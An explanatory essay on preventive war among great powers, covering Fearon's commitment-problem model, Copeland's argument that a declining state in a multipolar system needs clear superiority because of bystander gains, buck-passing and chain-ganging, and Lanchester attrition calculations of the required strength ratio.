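# Bystander gains and the threshold for preventive war among several great powers

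## Decline, preventive war and the number of great powers

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because its leaders fear having to fight, or give way, from a weaker position later. The attacker is typically a declining state, which expects to lose strength relative to others, and the target is a rising state, which expects to gain it. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, not as a war of conquest. The political scientist James Fearon cites this judgement in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) as a sign of how common the motive is. Scholars have long disagreed about whether wars among the strongest states are more likely when there are two such states or several.

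In this literature, a great power is a state strong enough to put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the system. A system is a set of states that have to take one another into account. A bipolar system has two great powers, as when the United States and the Soviet Union faced each other after 1945. A multipolar system has three or more, like Europe before 1914. In *The Origins of Major Wars* (2000), Dale Copeland reserves the term "major war" for an all-out war that involves all the great powers and could eliminate one or more of them. Theorists also tend to simplify by treating a state as one person with one set of aims, so "the state expects" is shorthand for what its leaders expect.

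Relative power is a state's strength measured against that of others. Suppose a state grows from 100 units of strength to 120 over ten years while its only rival grows from 50 to 120. The first state has grown stronger, but its share of the total has dropped from two thirds to a half. "Decline" nearly always means this loss of relative power. Germany's leaders worried in 1914 because Russia seemed to be growing faster, although Germany was not getting weaker in absolute terms. A state can even lose relative power by winning a war, if the war uses up strength that other states keep.

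A state wages preventive war because of how it expects the balance of strength to shift over the coming years, and it may gain nothing from surprise. In preemptive war, which is easily confused with preventive war, the attacker wants the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares preemption to the problem of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

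### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

The familiar explanation of preventive war is that the declining state expects an attack later and so attacks first. Fearon pointed out that this does not explain why the two states fail to reach a settlement. War is costly for both sides, so both would do better to agree without fighting to the division of territory or influence that a war would produce. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has every reason to offer concessions. And if war will still be costly in ten years, it is not obvious why the rising state would attack then either.

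His answer is a commitment problem, meaning that the rising state cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain. It can promise to be content with its present share, but once it is stronger it can ask for more, and the declining state, by then weaker, will concede more rather than fight. No authority stands above states to enforce the promise, a condition political scientists call anarchy (the absence of a common government, not chaos). The declining state can foresee all this, and it compares a war today with the settlement it would have to accept later.

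*Applications* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2023), a set of lecture slides for an international relations course, reduces the argument to two rounds of bargaining. In a numerical example, two states dispute a territory worth 100 units per round. If they fight, the winner keeps the territory for good and each side loses 10 units to the fighting. The rising state has a 20 percent chance of winning a war in the first round and a 60 percent chance in the second. Both sides know all the figures.

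In the first round, the declining state expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, and the rising state expects 20 − 10 = 10. Any split that gives the declining state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting, so they would have no reason to fight if this were the only round.

The second round rules out a peaceful settlement. If peace lasts until then, the declining state can expect only 40 − 10 = 30 from a war, so the rising state can demand the other 70. Even if the declining state receives the whole 100 today, it gets at most 130 over the two rounds. If it attacks today, it has an 80 percent chance of holding the territory in both rounds, which is worth 160, or 150 after subtracting the cost of war.

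| What the declining state can expect | Round one | Round two | Cost of war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks now | 80 | 80 | 10 | 150 |
| It waits, and the rising state gives it everything in round one | 100 | 30 | 0 | 130 |
| The rising state promises it 80 in each round and keeps the promise | 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 |

The declining state therefore attacks, even if its rival offers it the entire territory in the first round. War leaves both states worse off than an 80–20 split in both rounds, which would give the declining state 160 and the rising state 40. The rising state gets only 30 from war (two rounds at 20, less 10). But it cannot credibly promise to keep to the 80–20 split, because it could take 70 instead of 20 in the second round.

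In the MIT slides, where both rounds count equally, war follows whenever the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles, and here it triples. Had it risen only from 20 to 35 percent, the declining state could have expected 55 units in the second round, and the rising state could have kept the peace by giving up 95 of the 100 units in the first. A modest rise therefore leads to a lopsided bargain, in which the rising state concedes most of the first round in return for its stronger position in the second. War occurs only when the shift is so large that no first-round concession could compensate the declining state.

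Raising the cost of war does little to prevent it in this model. If the cost rises to 40 for each side, the declining state's return from attacking falls to 120. Its return from waiting falls by the same amount, to 100, because the rising state can demand more when its rival has more to lose from a fight. The declining state prefers to wait only when the cost exceeds 60, or 30 percent of the total at stake over the two rounds.

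Fearon's own version runs over endless rounds. Write p₁ for the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ for its chance from the next round onward, c for the declining state's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) for how much a state values the next round compared with this one. The declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With the same odds as before and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.01c. Even a cost of four rounds of the territory's yield would not deter the declining state from war. A more patient state gives less weight to the cost of fighting relative to a permanent loss of bargaining power.

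### What the declining state is afraid of

In the example, no second war occurs. The rising state grows, asks for more and gets it. Fearon's main correction to the familiar account is that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. In his reading, the United States aimed to stop one state from gaining enough control over oil to have a great deal of leverage.

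His other illustration is 1914. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and leaders in Vienna and Berlin feared that a pro-Slav policy there would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might well have wanted to promise restraint to avoid being attacked, but the promise would have been worthless. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been drawn to pursue one.

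In the model, the two sides agree about who is stronger and by how much, and each understands what the other wants. Neither side is malicious, so better intelligence or friendlier intentions would not by themselves remove the problem. Where power can be transferred, however, a rising state can avoid this problem and gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" in this way. A state that acquired territory let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it.

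It is less certain how much history this explains. Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if the cases under it share nothing except that states cannot make binding promises. He traces preventive war and preemptive attack to one underlying mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, which gives researchers something specific to look for. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that a rising state in Fearon's and Powell's models should keep the peace while its position improves, yet they class Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought. Copeland instead classes Germany as a strong state whose leaders went to war in 1914 and 1939 only after they came to expect decline. Some of this disagreement is about measurement. A state can be gaining in arms while it falls behind in the economic and potential strength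 that will decide the balance later, so anyone who calls a state "declining" has to specify which kind of strength they mean.

### Two great powers or several

The reasoning so far involves two states. The dispute over whether more great powers make war likelier is older, and it began without much attention to decline. Classical realists, the school of Hans Morgenthau, held that a state attacks when it is much stronger than its rivals and holds back when strength is balanced. On that view several great powers are safer than two, because alliances can shift. If one state pulls ahead, the others can combine against it, while in a bipolar system the weaker power has no ally large enough to restore the balance and can only build up its own arms. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) is the best-known statement of this view. It argues that war should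 become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two great powers towards many. The case rests partly on the number of relationships between powers. Two powers have one and five have ten, so with five, no government can focus as much on a single enemy.

Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argues that the same multiplication of relationships is dangerous. With several great powers, leaders miscalculate because they cannot be sure who threatens whom or who will deal with a threat. An aggressor can hope that its possible enemies will fail to unite, as Waltz thinks the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did before the First World War and Hitler did before the Second. Allies of roughly equal strength also draw one another into wars. In 1914 Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse without being left alone in the middle of Europe, and Russia could not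 let Germany defeat France, so any partner could commit its allies to war but could not restrain them. Waltz contrasts this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States refused to support a British and French military operation in Egypt and put financial pressure on one of them. The United States could do this because its own security did not depend on theirs.

Two great powers, by contrast, watch each other closely and respond to everything. They tend to err by overreacting, which Waltz considered the lesser evil because at worst it leads to needless arms spending and perhaps some limited wars. That limit is hard to accept given the Cuban missile crisis. His evidence also comes largely from the Cold War, a single case in which nuclear weapons gave both sides a separate reason for caution. Copeland points out that Sparta and Athens, and later Carthage and Rome, went to war as pairs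 of roughly equal great powers. The outbreak of war in 1914 is also awkward for the classical realists, because the balance between two closely matched alliances did not keep the peace.

The two camps have also not always meant the same thing by "stability". Deutsch and Singer used the word to cover the absence of large-scale war as well as the survival of the system and of most of its members. Waltz began with a similar definition, under which a stable system lasted and adjusted peacefully, but a note in *Unrest Assured* records that between 1964 and 1979 he dropped peaceful adjustment and kept only durability. A system can last for centuries despite frequent wars, so its durability is poor evidence of how often its members fight.

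Copeland agrees with those who think several great powers are safer than two, but for a different reason. In his theory, a declining state among several great powers needs clear military superiority before it is likely to start a major war, whereas a declining state facing only one other great power may attack when the two are roughly equal.

In 1898 British and French expeditions met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and the two countries came close to war. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), follows the political scientist Christopher Layne in crediting the peace to their fear of a third power, Germany. The bargaining example above includes only two states, which share the territory and bear all the losses from a war over it. What changes for a declining state when a third great power is a bystander?

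## Copeland's argument that a declining state needs clear superiority

If a declining state attacks a rising one, a third great power can join the victim, or it can stay out and keep its full strength while the fighters use up theirs. Copeland thinks either prospect should hold a declining state back unless it is much stronger than each of the others. He made the case in a 1996 article and developed it in his 2000 book as "dynamic differentials theory". The differentials are the gaps in strength between great powers, and they are dynamic because leaders care where the gaps are heading as well as how large they are now.

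### Who starts a major war

Copeland assumes that states act rationally, seek security, and cannot be sure what other states will want in the future. A declining state can therefore have a reason for preventive war even if it does not think its rival hostile, because the rival's aims may change by the time the rival is stronger. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the declining state knows exactly what its rival wants.

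If uncertainty is the problem, a declining state might do better to learn more before it fights. *Hedging for Better Bets* uses a formal model to show that limited containment, short of war, gives the rising state less to gain from faking friendliness, which makes its cooperation a more believable sign of good intentions. But this cooperation is evidence only of the current government's intentions, and Copeland's declining state also worries about later governments.

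The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow doubts that security is the usual motive for war. In his data on wars since 1648, rising, great and dominant powers fought far more often for standing than for security or material interest. This weakens Copeland's argument less than it seems to, because standing depends on rank, and a state that wins a war but drops behind a bystander has lost rank. The objection is stronger for leaders who fight out of revenge or wounded pride, since they may not consider what they could lose.

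From these premises, Copeland identifies the attacker by elimination. A rising state, whether it wants security or status, has no reason to attack early because it can get the same things more easily by waiting. A weak state cannot hope to win. That leaves the state with the strongest military, once its leaders expect to lose their lead. *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* (韦 2002), a Chinese review of the book, points out that, on this argument, every major war must be a preventive war.

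A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin had argued nearly the opposite, that the challenger attacks while it is still rising, as it draws level with the leading state, to win the rewards that the existing order denies it. Copeland objects that they never explain why the challenger does not wait, and that they consider only the two strongest states. Considering only two states may be enough for a bipolar system, but it leaves out the third-, fourth- and fifth-ranked powers that leaders in a multipolar system must also worry about. The dispute is still open. Henripin (2007), in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, built a game-theoretic model of power shifts, applied it to Britain and Germany before 1914, and concluded that the war came from a German challenge to the British-led order.

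Copeland argues that only some kinds of decline make war likely. He separates military power from economic power (the total size of the economy) and from potential power, meaning the population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land that a state can later turn into output. Decline is dangerous when a state leads in military power but trails in the other two, because building more arms cannot offset the decline for long. He contrasts this situation, and long economic stagnation, with "power oscillations", the temporary setbacks that follow a rival's success in an arms race or in finding allies. Oscillations tend to produce hard-line policies and crises. Leaders are likely to choose war only when they face a deep and irreversible decline, and even then they will prefer a crisis if it can halt the decline at less risk.

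In 2000 Copeland applied this argument to the United States, which then led China in all three kinds of power and could safely continue its policy of engagement. He expected American leaders to face a harder choice in a decade or two if China kept growing. Their decision would depend less on China's goodwill than on how deep and irreversible they judged their country's decline to be.

### What a third great power adds

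Copeland argues that a declining state in a multipolar system needs superiority over each of the other great powers individually. His model is Germany in 1914 and 1939, which was stronger than any one opponent, though the coalition against it was about as strong as Germany and its minor partners combined. He calls the necessary lead "significant" but does not specify the superiority threshold, which is the lowest ratio of the attacker's strength to a rival's at which starting the war is rational.

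Suppose that three great powers have 100 units of strength each, and that one of them expects to decline and attacks the rising state. If the attacker wins, the third power will face a neighbour enlarged by conquest and have no ally left. If it fears being next, it joins the victim now, and the attacker has 100 units against an opposing coalition's 200. In a 2024 article, Motin finds this pattern in three ancient systems of three powers, among them the Hellenistic kingdoms and China's Three Kingdoms. The two weaker powers showed a strong tendency to ally against the strongest, but this did not keep the peace. Motin also concludes that three-power systems are more prone to devastating wars than systems with two great powers or with more than three.

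Suppose that no coalition forms. The attacker destroys the rising state it feared but loses 60 of its 100 units to attrition, the losses that even a winner suffers. It now faces a neighbour two and a half times as strong. The neighbour's advantage is a bystander gain, which comes entirely from the losses of those who fought.

In a bipolar system, the same victory with the same losses leaves the attacker as the only great power. No third state can rescue the victim or exploit the winner's exhaustion, so the attacker need only consider whether its odds are better now than they will be later. A state with a 45 percent chance of winning today and a 20 percent chance in ten years may decide to attack now. Copeland therefore sets a lower threshold for war in bipolar systems, where he thinks even the second-ranked state may sometimes attack.

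The contrast depends on counting the great powers correctly. The Strategy Bridge's *The Thucydides Fallacy* criticizes two-sided readings of the war between Sparta and Athens for leaving out Persia and Macedon. Persian money paid for the fleet with which Sparta finally won, and Macedon subdued the Greek cities within seventy years of that victory. Macedon poses little difficulty for Copeland's two-power reading, since nobody in 431 BC could have counted it as a great power, but Persia is harder to dismiss.

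The bystander gain also fits awkwardly with Copeland's definition of a major war, which excludes any war that one great power sits out. As 韦 notes, the book excludes the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 because it was between two countries. The bystander gain explains why a declining state would hesitate to take on its rivals one at a time, so much of the evidence about it must come from smaller wars that Copeland does not count.

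### Joining or staying out

The more a third power gains by staying out, the less reason it has to join. If it does join, it suffers losses of its own and gives up most of the bystander gain. An attacker therefore cannot face both dangers at full strength in the same war, so adding them together would be a mistake.

Copeland's best reply is that either danger is enough, because the attacker is worse off than it would be in a two-power system whatever the third power does. That is true, but the two dangers do not require the same degree of superiority. Defeating two great powers usually takes more strength than defeating one with tolerable losses, so an attacker that is confident of the third power's neutrality needs less superiority than one that expects a coalition.

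Waltz thought multipolar systems were prone to two opposite errors, following reckless allies into war ("chain-ganging") and leaving others to stop an aggressor ("buck-passing"), but he did not say when to expect which. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, proposed that the choice depends on whether leaders think attack or defence has the advantage. If the leaders of third powers expect quick conquest, they cannot wait, because the victim may fall before help arrives. If they expect a long struggle, they have reason to stay out, because the victim can probably hold out alone and even a victorious aggressor will be too worn down to threaten onlookers who have kept their full pre-war strength.

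The second of those reasons is Copeland's bystander gain, seen from the bystander's side. This makes his argument much easier to defend. The expectation of a long war keeps third powers out, but it also makes victory look ruinous to the attacker. When everyone expects a short war, the attacker can hope to win with few losses, but the others rush to join. As long as the attacker and bystanders have the same expectations of the war, the attacker should have to worry about at least one of these dangers.

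Russia's behaviour before the two world wars depended heavily on this belief. In 1910 the Russian General Staff expected Germany to strike east first if war broke out over the Balkans, but still resisted a tighter alliance with France. After about 1911 Russian planners thought Germany would almost certainly attack France first. They then committed themselves more firmly to helping France, because they now expected a decision in the west within weeks and feared a separate peace that would leave Germany free to attack Russia. A simple fear of being next should have made them less willing to help. Some Russians wanted to wait and exploit Germany's weakness after a bloody victory over France, but they lost the argument. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

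By the end of 1939 the Soviet Union was in much the same position. A war with Germany was likely in the long run, France would probably have to fight first, and a delay of two or three years would improve Soviet odds. Stalin passed the buck, which Christensen and Snyder attribute to his greater faith in defence. They discount ideology as an explanation because the French republic and the Tsar had formed a close alliance despite their ideological differences.

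Problems arise when the attacker and the bystanders expect different kinds of war. The four combinations of expectations are shown below, with cases from Christensen and Snyder's account.

| | Bystanders expect a quick war | Bystanders expect a long war |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker expects a quick war** | Others join at once, so the attacker must be able to beat a coalition (1914) | Others stay out and victory looks cheap, so neither danger restrains the attacker (1938–40) |
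| **Attacker expects a long war** | Others join and victory looks costly, so the threshold is at its highest | Others stay out, but victory looks costly (late 1880s) |

In the late 1880s each of Germany's opponents looked impregnable, and Germany attacked none of them. In the late 1930s France, Britain and the Soviet Union still believed that defence was strong, while Hitler was more willing to gamble on attack. Their belief made them less willing to help one another but did not deter him. In 1914 both sides expected the war to be decided quickly, and Germany went to war even though a coalition against it was almost certain. The 1914 case weakens Copeland's argument less than it seems to, because Copeland cites an estimate that Germany's actual military power that year was close to that of Britain, France and Russia combined.

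A state can also join a war without committing its full strength. Britain entered the First World War in 1914 with an expeditionary force of about four divisions and left most of the fighting on land to France and Russia. Lord Kitchener, who ran the War Office, wanted Britain to have the strongest army of any belligerent when peace was made. Britain changed this policy decisively only in 1916, when France was near exhaustion and Russia seemed likely to drop out. A state can thus pursue a bystander gain from inside a coalition, and an attacker may at first face only part of the coalition's strength.

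This theory of buck-passing rests mainly on two wars, and beliefs about attack and defence were sometimes excuses for passing the buck. During the Munich crisis of 1938, the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an assault on Germany's western fortifications would be a new Somme, but told the British prime minister that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that the wish to pass the buck partly drove French military estimates. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) challenges their account of 1914 on more basic grounds. It argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War did not start that way. The buck-passing half of the theory, which matters more for the bystander gain, does not depend on that dispute.

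### What the bystander gain takes for granted

A little notation shows where the argument could fail. Let the attacker have strength a and the bystander c. The attacker loses ℓ in the war and adds g by taking over the loser's land, industry and people. Its strength relative to the bystander's is a/c before the war and

(a − ℓ + g)/c

afterwards. The bystander gains on the attacker only if ℓ is larger than g. In the earlier example the attacker lost 60 units and took nothing. If it had also captured 60 units' worth of usable resources, it would have ended level with the bystander and rid of its rival.

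Copeland's argument requires ℓ to be large, so it assumes a long war with heavy losses. Some wars between great powers are short. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940. But an attacker can rarely count on a quick victory against an opponent of similar strength. Germany also planned to defeat France quickly in 1914, and four years of attrition followed. Clear superiority makes a short war more likely, so easy victories by much stronger states fit the theory. Easy victories over equals fit it less well, because a leader who expects one may attack well below Copeland's threshold.

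Conquest can also strengthen the conqueror, which makes g large. When Germany dismembered Czechoslovakia, it eliminated a potential opponent with 34 divisions and captured the Skoda arms works. Christensen and Snyder report that by 1941, 40 percent of German steel production came from outside the country's 1937 borders, so conquest and annexation had added two thirds to what the old territory produced. In Copeland's defence, Germany took much of this from small states or in short campaigns, and a long war between equals tends to wreck what the winner hopes to seize. The bystander may also take some of the spoils. In Motin's three-power systems, when one great power collapsed, both survivors had a strong interest in seizing as much of it as possible. A conqueror that does gain also frightens the remaining powers more, which brings back the danger of a coalition.

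The weakest assumption is that the bystander is as dangerous as the rising rival. Suppose that without a war the rival would grow to 160 units while the other two states stayed at 100. If the declining state waits, it will have 100 units against the rival's 160, and a possible ally. If it fights the costly war, it will have 40 against the bystander's 100. The ratios favor waiting. But if the bystander is a distant naval power with no designs on the declining state's territory, the declining state may reasonably prefer facing that power's 100 units to facing a hostile neighbor's 160.

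Copeland can answer that every state's future intentions are uncertain, so a state that fears its rival because aims can change should not trust the bystander indefinitely either. This is consistent, but it does not fully support his argument. Leaders rank threats by distance, borders and past conduct as well as by size, and his own historical account shows this. In 韦's summary, Copeland traces Germany's decisions in both world wars mainly to fear of Russia's growth. Leaders who single out one power in this way will accept some gain by the others to stop that power.

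The notation also holds c constant, as if the war did the bystander no harm. Copeland's later books cast doubt on that. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, he argues in them that great powers depend on foreign markets, trade routes and raw materials, and that their leaders treat access to these as a security need. A bystander that sold much of its output to the two fighters, or bought essential goods from them, could end the war weaker than it began.

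### How an attacker could lower the threshold

An attacker can try to influence how a third power reacts, most simply by offering it concessions to stay out. In August 1939 Germany offered the Soviet Union eastern Poland and a free hand in much of the Baltic, and in return removed the risk of a Soviet alliance with the West. Such concessions make a coalition less likely by increasing the bystander's gain, which is a drawback under Copeland's argument, because the neutral power acquires territory as well as saving its strength. The bystander also has reason to doubt the offer, since the attacker can take the concessions back once it has beaten its rival, as Germany tried to do in 1941. A bystander that foresees this will want the concessions in advance, in a form that makes it harder to attack.

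Partnership deals with both dangers better, because a third power that joins the attack cannot join the victim and takes losses of its own. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that states may join the stronger side for gain, although scholars have mostly assumed that they resist a growing power. It is hard to make a partner do its share, because each partner would like the other to bear the worst of the fighting. In 1938 the Soviet Union promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did so too. Poland lay in the way and Romania's railways could carry few troops, so France would have done most of the fighting. Christensen and Snyder see the offer as an attempt to lure France and Germany into a war that would exhaust both. An attacker's partner could also promise help and then leave most of the fighting to the attacker.

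The attacker can also take its victims one at a time, in steps that seem too small for a third power to fight over. Waiting then leaves the bystanders worse off. In September 1938 an attack on Czechoslovakia would have tied down most of the German army and left eight divisions in the west, behind a line with 517 bunkers. A year later, during the invasion of Poland, Germany had 35 divisions and 11,283 bunkers in the west. France refused to fight in 1938 but declared war in 1939, under worse conditions, largely because Britain had by then promised to help.

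Speed helps most, since a fast victory keeps attrition low and gives other states no time to join the war. But it prevents a coalition from forming only if those states do not expect it. Before 1914, the expectation of a rapid German blow against France drove Russia into a tighter alliance. By 1940, most leaders had stopped believing in rapid victories. Even Hitler expected only a limited success from the armoured thrust through the Ardennes, and the collapse of France astonished Stalin, who had counted on a long war in the west.

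## How much superiority: calculations from models of attrition

Putting a number on the lead Copeland has in mind requires a rule for how much strength the winner of a war loses. The best-known rule comes from *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester.

### The square law

In hand-to-hand fighting, Lanchester reasoned, each man faces about one opponent at a time, so a general who brings twice as many men gains little. Guns change this because many of them can aim at one target. Each unit then destroys enemy units at a steady rate, and a side's daily losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If A and B are the sizes of two equally effective forces,

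dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA,

where k is the number of enemy units that one unit destroys per day. It follows that A² falls at the rate 2kAB, and so does B². The difference A² − B² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, and a side of strength a that wipes out a side of strength b has √(a² − b²) left.

Under this rule, a moderate lead in numbers greatly reduces the winner's losses. In one of Lanchester's examples, 1,400 men destroy 1,000 and lose only about 400. The outcome also depends heavily on whether enemies fight together. An army of 50,000 is an even match for one of 40,000 followed by another of 30,000, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies combine first, their 70,000 men have nearly twice the fighting strength of the 50,000.

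The rule squares the size of a force but not the quality of its units. In an example from MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2005), a force twice as large beats one whose units are three times as effective, because 2² is more than 3.

### One rival and one bystander

Suppose, for illustration, that the rising rival and the bystander each have strength 1 and the attacker has strength *a*.

In a system of two great powers, the attacker only has to win, which it does whenever a is above 1, so the threshold is 1.

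If a bystander stays out, the attacker also has to consider how much strength it will have left. To end the war level with the bystander, it needs √(a² − 1) to be at least 1, so a must be at least √2, or about 1.41. An attacker that starts at 1.2 would beat its rival but fall from 120 percent of the bystander's strength to 66 percent (√0.44 ≈ 0.66).

If the bystander joins the rival from the start, the attacker faces a combined strength of 2 and must exceed that.

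Ending level with the bystander is a modest aim, since an attacker that starts at 1.41 loses its whole lead. It is still a sensible threshold, because if the attacker ended weaker than the bystander, the bystander could attack next and win.

A third power can also send part of its strength and keep the rest at home, as Britain did in 1914. If it sends half, the attacker has to destroy a combined force of 1.5 and still have enough left to match the 0.5 held back, which requires an initial strength of √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.58. If it sends a quarter, the attacker needs 1.46. A small expeditionary force raises the threshold only slightly above the 1.41 required by the bystander gain alone.

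Other changes to the example matter more. The table's figures for the defender's advantage come from a formula in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026). An attacker needs more than √e times as many units as the defender to destroy a force whose units are e times as effective as its own.

| Change to the example | Strength the attacker needs to end level with the bystander |
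|---|---|
| No change | 1.41 |
| The attacker gains spoils worth half the rival's original strength | 1.12 |
| The bystander grows by 20 percent during the war | 1.56 |
| The bystander loses 20 percent of its strength through lost trade | 1.28 |
| The rival's units are twice as effective because they are defending | 1.73 |
| The attacker loses as many units as it destroys (the linear law) | 2.00 |

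Spoils lower the threshold so much because the attacker adds them directly to its surviving strength. With spoils of 0.5, it needs a surviving strength of only 0.5, so the threshold is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12. If the attacker could take over everything the rival had before the war, the threshold would fall back to 1 and the bystander would make no difference. That would require the rival's factories and population to survive the war intact.

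### How well the square law fits real battles

The last row of the table uses Lanchester's other rule, the linear law, under which the winner keeps a − b. Destroying a rival of strength 1 therefore reduces the attacker's strength by 1, however large the attacker's lead. Lanchester thought the law suited hand-to-hand fighting and long-range fire into an area where the gunners cannot pick out targets.

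The square law has little support from historical land battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests against historical data, none of which could establish the law. Lanchester himself wrote that it applied to land operations broadly, if imperfectly, with exceptions for cases such as troops who had dug in, so the article goes too far in saying that he did not expect his equations to apply on land.

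Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily figures from two large Second World War battles and found that none of the basic laws fitted well. Another analysis of Kursk, which Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) cite in *Putting the art before the force*, counted only the troops who fought each day. In that analysis, the linear law explained 62 percent of the variation in losses, the square law explained 29 percent, and the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own size, explained 54 percent.

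Pincombe and colleagues then ran their own test on Kursk and found the reverse of what the square law implies. On days when the Soviets had a larger share of the men in action, they also suffered a larger share of the losses. Commanders may have sent more men where they expected hard fighting, although Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern.

Larger samples give similar results. In *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, Hartley and Kruse (1989) used data from more than 170 land battles and the Battle of Britain, and concluded that losses follow a rule somewhere between the linear and the logarithmic. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air campaigns do not follow the square law either, although Lanchester expected it to hold there, and that attackers and defenders lose aircraft in different patterns.

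These results imply a threshold for the attacker's strength. In a general version of the model that MacKay describes, a winner with initial strength a that defeats a rival with initial strength b keeps (aⁿ − bⁿ)^(1/n), where n is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. To end the war level with a bystander as strong as the rival was at the start, the attacker needs 2^(1/n) times the rival's initial strength.

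| Rule for losses | n | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 2 | 1.41 |
| Osipov's rule for large battles (1915) | 1.5 | 1.59 |
| Linear law | 1 | 2.00 |
| Hartley's fit to a range of battles | 0.7 | 2.69 |

Under the pure logarithmic law, two equally effective sides lose the same percentage of their strength each day. A numerical lead doesn't reduce the attacker's percentage losses, and the threshold depends on how long the war lasts. If each side loses 40 percent, the attacker must start with 1.67 times the bystander's strength to end the war as strong as the bystander.

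So if the square law doesn't hold for land war, 1.41 is probably too low, which helps Copeland's case. But it would be rash to put much weight on 2.69. MacKay notes that the best-fitting values vary enormously from battle to battle, which makes the general model nearly useless for predicting a single battle. A war between great powers is also a long series of battles in which both sides replace much of what they lose, so a rule that fitted single battles perfectly might still fail for the whole war.

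None of these rules includes chance, so the stronger side always wins. In real wars, weather, misjudgement and poor intelligence can reverse the result, as Liang and Zhong (2025) point out in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*. They add chance to the square law to test the military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength on each main line of advance. In their model, whether this rule holds depends mostly on the two sides' relative effectiveness and on how many losses they will tolerate. The rule concerns strength at the point of attack, so it does not mean that a state needs three times its rival's total strength. But a state with a lead of 20 percent cannot count on winning, let alone on winning with few losses.

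### The cost of waiting

A state in deep decline may do better by fighting than by staying at peace, even if it ends the war weaker than the bystander. Suppose that without a war the rival would double its strength to 2 while the other two powers stayed the same. An attacker at 1.2 would then have 60 percent of the strength of the strongest other power. If it fights now, it ends up with 66 percent. By this measure war is slightly better, even though the attacker is far below 1.41.

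More generally, if the rival would grow to G times its present strength, war leaves the attacker better placed whenever a is greater than G/√(G² − 1).

| Growth of the rival without a war | Strength at which war beats waiting |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.67 |
| 50 percent | 1.34 |
| 100 percent | 1.15 |
| 200 percent | 1.06 |

A state that expects its rival to grow by only 25 percent should wait even if it is 1.5 times as strong as that rival, although it could win and still be stronger than the bystander. If it expects the rival to triple in strength, a lead of 6 percent is enough to make war the better choice. These results agree with Copeland's view that only deep decline leads to major war. They also mean that no single threshold of superiority applies to every declining state.

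War's advantage, 66 percent against 60, is small and depends on the forecast being right. Suppose the rival may either double or not grow at all. War then gives the better average result only if the declining state is about 90 percent sure that the rival will double. The comparison also ignores allies. If the declining state waits, it and the bystander together have 2.2 against the rival's 2. If it fights, it has 0.66 against the bystander's 1, and it has destroyed the only other great power that could have helped it.

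Spoils can offset the attacker's losses. If the attacker at 1.2 captures half of the rival's original strength, it ends the war at 116 percent of the bystander's strength, compared with 60 percent if it waits. For a state in deep decline, the decision to attack may depend more on whether conquest adds to its strength than on the exact size of its lead.

### When all three powers fight

The calculations so far fix in advance who fights whom. Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, let each side choose its targets as the war goes on. Side j loses strength at the rate

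dxⱼ/dt = −Σ αᵢⱼθᵢⱼxᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other sides. Here xᵢ is the strength of side i, θᵢⱼ is the rate at which one of its units destroys units of side j, and αᵢⱼ is the share of its fire that it aims at j. Each side tries to maximise its own final strength minus the final strength of everyone else:

Vᵢ = xᵢ(∞) − Σ xⱼ(∞).

A side that cannot survive therefore still wants the eventual winner to be as weak as possible.

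In the model, either one side is strong enough to destroy all the others combined, and does so, or all the sides wear one another down to nothing. With three equally effective sides, the first outcome requires a > b + c, so the threshold in the running example is again 2.

Two equal powers can keep a stronger attacker from gaining on them if it is no more than twice as strong as each of them. Suppose the attacker has a strength of 1.5 and the others have a strength of 1 each. The attacker divides its fire evenly, while each weaker power aims three quarters of its fire at the attacker and one quarter at the other weaker power. The attacker then loses 1.5 units for every 1 that each of the others loses, so all three shrink by the same percentage. If the attacker's strength is 2, the weaker powers have to aim all their fire at it to keep pace. Above 2, they can't keep pace even by doing that.

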